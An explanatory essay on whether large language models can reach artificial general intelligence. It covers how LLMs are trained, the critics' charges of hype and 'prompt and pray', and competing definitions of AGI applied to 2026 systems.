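# Can large language models reach artificial general intelligence, and is the field built on hype?

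## How large language models work, and what the critics say about them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on LLMs, and so do the "agents" that now write software or search the web for users. LLMs are a type of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. Several of the companies that build LLMs are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Critics say that LLMs will not lead to AGI, that the field has misrepresented its results, and that much of the work built on these models amounts to wording a request and hoping the model responds well.

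### Tokens and the training loss

An LLM works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), an introduction for non-specialists, describes the usual way to build the list of tokens. The builders start with all the individual characters, find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, add that pair to the list as a new token, and repeat until the list is as long as they want. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Words in a language that appears little in the text are split into many small tokens, which affects how well the model handles them.

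Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs. The software can pick the most probable token or draw one at random, weighted by the probabilities. The random draw is one reason the same question can get different answers.

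To train the model, its builders need a number that measures how bad its predictions are. This number is the loss. The training text itself supplies the true next token at every position. If the model gave that token probability p, the loss at that position is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training loss over N tokens is the average:

loss = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

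where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the true token at position i, given all the tokens before it.

Serrano and colleagues imagine a model with a vocabulary of three words. After "banana banana banana", it gives "apple" a probability of 0.1, "banana" 0.6 and "orange" 0.3. If the next word is "banana", the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. For "orange" it would be 1.20, and for "apple" 2.30. If the model gave the correct words in a three-word stretch probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, its average loss would be 0.74, compared with 1.10 for a model that gave every word an equal chance. A small adjustment that raised the middle probability from 0.3 to 0.5 would lower the average to 0.57. Training consists of a vast number of such adjustments.

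The formula has no term for truth. When the context does not bring out a fact from the training data, the model still produces a fluent continuation, which may be false; researchers call this hallucination. But it is hard for a model to reach a low loss through fluency alone. To put a high probability on "1776" after "The Declaration of Independence was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year", a network has to store some history in its weights. Critics of LLMs tend to stress the formula, while defenders tend to stress what a network must contain to score well on it.

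### From pretraining to agents

Those numbers are the model's parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the parameters start at random values. The computer works out the loss on a batch of text, uses calculus to find which tiny change to each parameter would lower it fastest, makes those changes and repeats with the next batch. Serrano and colleagues compare this to walking downhill in the dark by feeling for the steepest slope. Recent models have processed trillions of words this way. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, made training at this scale practical because it processes all parts of a long text at once on graphics chips.

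A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more questions, as a worksheet would. Post-training teaches it to answer instead. Developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, then on ratings of competing answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, as in code and mathematics. After these stages the model still produces one token at a time, so "next-token predictor" still accurately describes the mechanism. The term is less accurate about what the probabilities represent, since they no longer estimate how a document on the web would have continued.

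The leading models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. To multiply 17 by 24, a model that answers at once has to get the first digit right with no intermediate result to draw on. A reasoning model can first write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68". Every token it produces is added to its input, so it can use both results to reach 408. Writing more steps also means doing more computation on the problem. During training, developers reward the final answer, so habits that lead to right answers more often, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach, become more common.

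An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, checks and repeated attempts. The model usually connects to tools through function calling. ACM Queue describes how developers list the available tools in a structured format, which lets the model draw on live data or run code. To fix a bug in a program, for example, the model outputs a request to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and adds the error message to the model's input. The model then outputs an edit, which the harness applies before running the tests again. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

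The more steps a task has, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. O'Reilly's *Beyond prompt and pray*, an article on business software, gives the example of a five-step chain in which each step succeeds 90% of the time, so the whole chain fails over 40% of the time. If a harness can detect a failed step and retry it once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the chain about 95%. This requires a reliable way to detect failures, such as a software test, and no such check exists for a business strategy.

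### Booms and disappointments since the 1950s

AI researchers have made large promises before. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the following decades mainly as a disappointment. Programs that impressed on toy problems failed at practical scale. Expert systems, which applied handwritten rules, supported a brief industry in the 1980s, followed by an "AI winter" that lasted through the 1990s and early 2000s. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but IBM lost billions trying to turn it into a healthcare business.

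In the 1990s, Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on speech technology, was among those promising natural spoken dialogue with machines, which he and many colleagues thought was a few years off. As Pieraccini (2026) recalls in *The AI Illusion*, they kept giving that estimate for decades, and reaching the goal took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. Natural spoken dialogue did arrive, but the forecasts were badly wrong about timing and method.

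In the 2010s, AI began to exceed expectations. Neural networks trained on large amounts of data beat the best players of Go and predicted the shapes of proteins. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months it had over 100 million users. It also got basic arithmetic wrong and made up evidence when challenged. The lawyer Steven Schwartz became famous for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

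As of December 2026, the strongest systems finish software tasks that take skilled people a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates each task by how long a human expert needs for it and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best figure at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

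In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. In the same update, however, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

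### The critics and their three charges

Five critics come up again and again in this dispute:

- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants systems that join neural networks to explicit symbols and rules.
- Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, left Meta to build "world models", which predict the results of actions, at his startup AMI, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports.
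- François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, favours combining neural networks with a search for short programs; Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, revives his 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years.
- Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wants agents that learn continually from their own experience instead of from human text.
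- Emily Bender, a linguist, co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", and she rejects the goal of AGI altogether.

The five critics disagree about what should replace LLMs. Sutton has long argued that methods that build in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that exploit more computation, which also counts against Marcus's programme. If LLMs stalled, that alone would not show which of the five was right.

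Critics who say that LLMs are not a route to AGI give different reasons. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, traced many weaknesses of the models of mid-2023 to things missing from their basic design, and concluded that improving them step by step was not a viable approach. LeCun's objection concerns the physical world. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he granted in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics, but pointed out that no car yet drives itself under all conditions, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. Marcus spoke of diminishing returns in an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call the term "a vague signifier", and if they are right, LLMs have no definite goal to reach.

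Intellectual dishonesty, unlike an honest mistake, means presenting evidence in a way that one knows, or could easily know, will mislead. Marcus was accusing AI leaders and the press of exaggerating progress before ChatGPT existed, as Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* shows. In April 2025, he went further, writing in a passage quoted by Mind Matters that the sellers of LLMs "appear to be making dodgy choices" to keep people from noticing that the models had fallen short of expectations. This allegation concerns what people knew and intended, so a disappointing model is not enough to prove it.

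"Pray and prompt", or "prompt and pray", is a complaint about method. In the routine O'Reilly's article describes, a developer collects some background documents, writes a prompt explaining the task, asks the model for a plan or a response, and trusts that it works. If it doesn't, the developer rewords the prompt and can learn what the new wording does only by trial and error. Rasa's *How to spot prompt and pray in disguise* makes the same complaint, though Rasa sells an alternative. Roth (2026), in *AI research is dead, long live AI*, applies it to academic work and estimates, without a count, that "easily half" of current AI papers are "a bag of prompts". Reiter (2026), in *Software engineering of prompts*, describes much the same loop of finding failures and adding rules to the prompt, but sees it as software engineering in a very unusual programming language.

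One of these criticisms can be true while another is false. O'Reilly's article condemns "prompt and pray" but still uses an LLM in the design it recommends. The model identifies what a customer is complaining about, and ordinary tested software decides whether to send a refund. Building a product carelessly would be a mistake even if the underlying model were on its way to AGI.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is an opposite case. Levent Alpöge produced it with Claude in November 2026, and a computer checked each step in the language Lean, so no one had to hope that the proof was correct. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, partly because a talented mathematician had guided the work for months. If Marcus is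 right, LLMs can fall short of AGI even where the "pray and prompt" charge plainly fails.

Marcus has also distinguished failure from dishonesty. He wrote of a disappointing model from Meta, in another passage that Mind Matters quotes, that "Meta did an experiment, and the experiment didn't work; that's science." A company could also mislead the public about a weak model one year and build AGI the next. Marcus added in his post on the Riemann proof that AI is not yet profitable enough to warrant the investment in it, which could be true even of a system that everyone agreed to call general.

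## What "artificial general intelligence" means, and whether it has arrived

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no test for AGI is generally accepted. LLMs reached AGI years ago by some definitions in serious use, but under others they still fall short or can't be judged because nobody has collected the necessary data.

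### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, and Goertzel brought it into AI research as the title of a book of papers in 2005. Its opposite was "narrow AI", a system that handles specific tasks and usually needs reprogramming when the task changes a little. Goertzel listed several related meanings of AGI, including roughly human-like intelligence and the ability to apply what one has learned in very different situations. He didn't think the lack of an exact definition mattered much, since biologists study life without agreeing on where it begins.

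Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates the range of tasks a system can handle from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first LLMs were clumsy, but people could ask them for almost anything expressible in words. Because of that range, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, Noema, 2023) declared that machines had achieved generality. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, AI far above the human level.

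### Four kinds of definition

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system that only equals people does not qualify. The charter has no rule for measuring "most", and counting jobs, hours or wages could give three different answers. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If AI made translation almost free, translation would become a smaller part of the economy, and a system that excelled at it would be further from AGI even though the system had not changed. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", with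 no mention of work.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a psychometric definition, under which AGI is AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying how people's results on different mental tests correlate. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and scores each out of 10, with a total of 100 counting as AGI.

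| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that learned routines do not solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
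| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but the score for memory storage stayed at zero. Developers work around this by putting everything a model might need, such as a whole codebase, into its input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to store new memories. They acknowledge that weighting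 the abilities equally is a choice. Another problem is that psychologists validated these tests on people. Someone who reads and reasons well on paper can usually do much else, but nobody has shown that the same holds for a machine. The best models of late 2026 are also much stronger than GPT-5, so its score of 57 is not a guide to their abilities.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence by learning. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 2,000. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent. In simplified form, with an average taken over a range of tasks:

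intelligence ≈ skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet divides by knowledge and experience because a developer can increase a system's skill by adding more of either. Enough practice data or handwritten rules will produce a system that performs well at a task but can do little else. The formula gives a degree of intelligence and sets no threshold for AGI, and Chollet proposes human intelligence as the benchmark for general AI. The formula is hard to apply to LLMs because no human has read trillions of words, which leaves no fair comparison. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, responds to Chollet that efficient learning is surely one sign of intelligence but probably not all that people mean by it.

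In Alan Turing's behavioural test of 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people (reported by Erika Johnson of the university). Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people conclude from such results that LLMs think, some deny that passing shows intelligence, and others deny that LLMs have passed.

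Later behavioural definitions cover many tasks instead of one conversation. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems by the range of tasks they can do and how well they do them. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), DeepMind placed leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and kept "Competent AGI", the label closest to the usual meaning of AGI, for a stage that no public system had reached.

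### The view that no intelligence is general

LeCun thinks all these definitions rest on a mistake. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that humans are specialists. On this account, evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and seeing, and people mistake those skills for the full range of possible skills because they cannot perceive what they lack. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever. It is not hard to write a program that beats him easily, so in their view humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is just much less bad than other people.

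Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

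That answer is correct, but it applies only to a very demanding sense of "general", the ability to do every computable task, which no finite system will ever have. Goertzel had already accepted in 2023 that no real system has unlimited generality, but he kept the term because some systems are clearly more general than others. A person can learn plumbing, tax law and the violin, while a chess program can't. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem treats all possible problems alike, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn, whereas the problems people care about share a great deal of structure.

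Their proposed replacement, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. Measuring how fast a system learns a new task is easier than listing every task it should already be able to do. But someone still has to decide what is "important", which is much like deciding what is economically valuable.

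The psychologist Pinker, writing about GPT-3 and its contemporaries, questioned why anyone should care whether the best driving software would also make a good babysitter. One reason is that a company with a system that can learn both jobs doesn't have to pay to build two.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature in February, argued that current LLMs meet any reasonable standard for general intelligence. The four of them work at UC San Diego, in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Their case has four premises:

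1. General intelligence consists of breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them, at about the level of an individual human.
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or superhuman ability.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines by the same standard.
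4. Current LLMs behave with the required breadth and depth.

Chen and colleagues set out three levels of evidence for the fourth premise, as Erika Johnson describes. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the argument doesn't need because very few humans achieve it. They hold that the best LLMs had reached the first two levels. They grant that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can still recognise clear cases on either side, such as a human and a pocket calculator.

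In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) points out that what intelligence is and how to detect it are separate questions. Critics have attacked the argument on both questions and on the facts.

### What the definition leaves out

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have since diluted it to mean high scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI).

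They are right about the emphasis, since most of the meanings Goertzel listed concern flexibility and transfer. But they also write that the older understanding stayed "broadly stable for many years", while Goertzel, who popularised the term, found no agreed definition. Marcus also co-authored the psychometric definition, under which AGI is a perfect score on a set of tests. Hendrycks and colleagues guard against the problem Marcus raises by advising testers to reword questions and by treating success on any one dataset as insufficient. Marcus can therefore accept tests as evidence of AGI without contradicting himself, provided they contain enough that is new to the system.

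Daniel Story raised another objection, about bodies, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* He noticed that Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. The charge is strange because their own starting point is human-centred. They could fix this by including only tasks a person could do by text, a choice similar to Hendrycks and colleagues' exclusion of motor skills. But that would narrow their claim, since much human thinking goes into handling objects and moving around.

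Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence needs its own goals, and compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes. The oracle example shows only that people would call such a thing intelligent, not that they would call it *generally* intelligent, which is the point in dispute.

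The most serious omission is learning. Critics often point out that children learn a concept from a few examples, while LLMs need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of their skill, but on Chollet's definition the two masters differ in intelligence. The example therefore assumes that equal skill means equal intelligence, which Chollet denies. It also ignores the slow master's ability to take up another game tomorrow and still know it next month. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, so without help from outside software it would start again each time. A definition that ignores this difference covers only what a system can do now.

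### Judging machines by their behaviour

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. A machine that merely looked up its answers in the table would behave perfectly but have no intelligence. This refutes anyone who *defines* intelligence as behaviour. Chen and colleagues can instead claim that behaviour is good *evidence* of intelligence. The table is a weaker objection to that claim, because it would not fit in the visible universe and so cannot be what produces an LLM's answers.

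Maudlin's second argument also concerns evidence. Inferring intelligence from behaviour means looking for the best explanation of that behaviour, and the best explanation has to fit everything one knows. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been making imitation fruit. Engineers trained LLMs to continue human writing, so human-sounding answers from an LLM are weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answers from a person. On this argument, applying different standards to the two is not biased.

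But this argument weakens as the behaviour becomes less like anything in the training text. A good essay on the causes of the First World War could draw heavily on other people's essays, but a correct proof that nobody had written before is much harder to attribute to imitation.

Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature. Vannacci argues that people do not fully understand how the human mind works, but they built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. In Vannacci's view, this is enough to explain what LLMs do without adding intelligence to the explanation, and establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

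This standard is too strict. Every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism, so no machine could meet it. The same reasoning would imply that humans aren't intelligent if neuroscientists explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons. "Token prediction" also explains less than Vannacci suggests. It describes how engineers trained the network and what form its output takes, but not how the network gets from a hard problem to a correct answer. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article with three others, told Erika Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged.

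Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a better way to connect mechanism with evidence. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. Few would credit the birds with flexible reasoning. They then describe a study by Loru and colleagues in which humans and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The humans and LLMs often gave the same ratings but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer.

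This is useful because it finds a difference in behaviour that a count of correct answers misses. It also bears on hallucination. Chen and colleagues answer complaints about hallucination by pointing out that people have false memories too, and often assert them confidently. But a commenter on Daily Nous observed that a human professor can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out. If LLMs are worse at this, they fall short of people in a way that matters for almost any job. Better training might fix it, though, and nothing in the study shows that it couldn't.

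Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that LLMs lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up and check their work. METR's time-horizon estimate of about twelve hours for Opus 4.6 suggests that the second claim is out of date. They also cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that few firms were earning meaningful returns from it. Both are weak evidence about intelligence, because firms may be slow to reorganise around a capable system, and a system can be profitable without being general.

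Chen and colleagues establish that LLMs have a breadth of ability that calculators and chess programs lack, and the events of 2026 have strengthened their claim about depth. Whether this amounts to AGI is less clear. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply, argues that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind the androids of science fiction, and that human-level intelligence is in any case a "grab bag of abilities". An LLM can have many of these abilities but be unable to keep learning, as most employers would expect a new recruit to do.

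### A theorem prover that cannot learn a chore

Suppose a system has proved several famous theorems, converses fluently, and controls a robot with good hands. Someone spends an afternoon showing it how to fold the household's laundry. A teenager would learn to do it by evening, but the system makes no progress and retains nothing from the lesson.

| Definition | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
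| Economic | Unknown | It depends on what share of valuable work the system does better than people, and two facts cannot settle that. |
| Psychometric | No | A system that retains nothing scores about 0 out of 10 for memory storage, so its total cannot pass 90. |
| Learning efficiency | No, if the scope includes housework | It gained no skill from an afternoon's experience. The theorems count only in proportion to the training they took. |
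| Turing's test | Yes, if judges take it for a person | The judge sees only text, and the system never has to fold anything. |
| Breadth and depth (the Nature article) | Yes, if it is as able in other fields | Neither movement nor quick learning is necessary. |
| No intelligence is general | The question is a bad one | The useful thing to measure is how fast it learns important tasks, and here it learned nothing. |

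Some of these verdicts depend on why the system failed. If it remembered the lesson perfectly and failed only because its hands were clumsy, its psychometric score would not suffer, because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill. It also matters what counts as one system. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, came from an unreleased model stronger than Astra, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting one system with the work of several. As of September, outside mathematicians had yet to scrutinise the proof.

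Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under performance-based definitions but failed under the psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions. It could not be judged under the economic definition because there was no evidence on how much labour AI had replaced. He did all the scoring himself. His sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts on particular systems are out of date, but the definitions still disagree because they count different things.

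### Moving the goalposts

Critics of AI are sometimes right to set a new requirement after a machine meets the old one, though defenders often complain that they do this every time. Many people once took chess as a sign of general intelligence, because the people who played it well seemed clever in other ways. Then programs that could do nothing else beat the world champion by searching through huge numbers of positions, which showed that chess was a bad test and that critics were right to drop it.

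The same reasoning gives a way to tell the two apart. Someone who retires a test should be able to name the ability it was meant to detect and point to a system that passes without it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can do this for the Turing test with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that fooled inexperienced judges with conversational tricks. This is harder with GPT-4.5, which passed the test and could also write programs and solve mathematics problems. Anyone who calls its success empty has to say which ability is missing. Continual learning is a much better candidate than "real" understanding with no specified way to test for it.

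A new requirement for AGI is suspect if people could not meet it. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than humans have and would learn and reason much better, but that describes superintelligence. In the same article, Goertzel complains that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself. That is no objection to calling it human-level, though his remark that it lacks a creative spark might be. Walsh is probably right that a trivial failure can be found, but a single one would prove little, since most adults also fail at something that some eight-year-old finds easy.

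AI companies can also change the definition of AGI to make it easier to meet. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered counting as AGI any AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that approach because the iPhone also earned billions without being intelligent. When Brockman announced the AGI era, he stressed that Astra could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets at superhuman speed, which is far short of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles of April 2026 put less weight on a future AGI than its 2018 charter did. There may be good reasons to drop a vague term, but a company that keeps using it to announce success ought to specify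 which definition its product has met.

Claims of AGI are easier to judge if the requirement is written down before the result is in. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that a system completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society notes that Marcus referred back to this list when Huang declared that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI even after Astra scored up to 99.9% on the organisation's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with software adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize says the puzzles measure progress towards systems that learn new skills efficiently, so its decision would be a retreat only if the puzzles were a complete test of AGI.

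## What it means to say that language models are "not a route" to AGI

Two people can agree on what AGI is and still mean different things when they say that LLMs are not a route to it. Critics use the phrase for at least four claims, each harder to defend than the one before:

1. **Not enough:** making today's models bigger will not produce AGI.
2. **Additions needed:** an LLM could be part of an AGI, but only together with something of a different kind.
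3. **Wrong foundation:** LLMs are a poor starting point, and researchers will have to replace them.
4. **Impossible:** no system of this kind could ever be generally intelligent, at any size or price.

Evidence for a weak claim does little to support a stronger one. For example, if a bigger model performs worse than expected, that suggests size alone is not enough, but the same model might do much better with a better memory.

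### Who holds which claim

The claim that language models are "not enough" has the most supporters. In early 2025, LeCun told AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). Many enthusiasts for scaling agree. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a podcast interview from June 2024, Patel told Chollet that these enthusiasts also expected models to need reinforcement learning or extra computation on hard problems, but thought this would be fairly simple to add to a large model. Chollet answered that the addition was "everything". OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 three months later, so the addition was probably easier to make than Chollet thought, though he may have been right that it was essential.

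If a larger model with the same design and training reached AGI, that would refute the claim that scaling alone is "not enough". But labs now change the training and the harness along with the size, so it would be hard to credit a success to size alone.

Marcus and Chollet both hold that LLMs need additions, symbolic rules in Marcus's case and a search for short programs in Chollet's. Chollet's evidence in 2024 came from ARC, a set of visual puzzles he had designed so that memorised answers would not help. Jack Cole had reached about 35% on it with a small language model of 240 million parameters. Cole trained the model on millions of generated puzzles, and his software then briefly retrained it on each test puzzle's own examples. Chollet said the score would be 1% or 2% without this retraining. A plain network that adapted equally well without added components would be evidence against Chollet's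 view. Marcus's view would be wrong if a network learned from examples to handle symbols reliably, because it would then not need a separate symbolic part.

In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), Voss and Jovanović argue that LLMs are the wrong foundation for AGI. They want systems designed from the start to learn new concepts in real time and keep them. An LLM gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They still expect LLMs to be useful for supplying a future AGI with general knowledge. Voss works at AIGO.ai, and the two have proposed a rival design.

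Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives another reason in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. Current models are large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass once from input to output. Russell argues that such a circuit has to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, so it needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps in what it learns. He points out that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

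This argument is about the resources needed, since it allows that a big enough circuit might come close. It applies best to a model that answers in one pass. A reasoning model runs its circuit thousands of times and reads its own earlier steps, so the whole process is a loop even though each run is not. An LLM-based system would refute both Russell's argument and that of Voss and Jovanović if it kept learning on the job and determined opponents could no longer find its gaps.

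People who claim that LLMs cannot lead to AGI need an argument from principle, usually a mathematical proof, because no number of failed models could prove this. A single LLM-based system that reached AGI would refute the claim. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) mentions commentators who think no method will ever produce AGI, but that is not a criticism of LLMs in particular.

### What still counts as a large language model

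The same prediction can come out true or false depending on how much of a system the word "LLM" covers.

| What "LLM" covers | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A bare text predictor | GPT-3 | The critics were right that it needed more. Developers have added a great deal since. |
| A model also trained by reward | o1 | The defenders gain ground, because the model reasons better with nothing but a network and the text it writes. |
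| A model with tools or a proof checker | Claude with Lean | Both sides can claim the success, depending on whether the tools count as the missing ingredient. |
| A team of agents | Copies of a model that divide up a project | Much depends on how people organise the team, so a result says less about any one model. |

Fletcher and Khan take the widest view. They think it is more useful to ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence than to ask which model is smartest.

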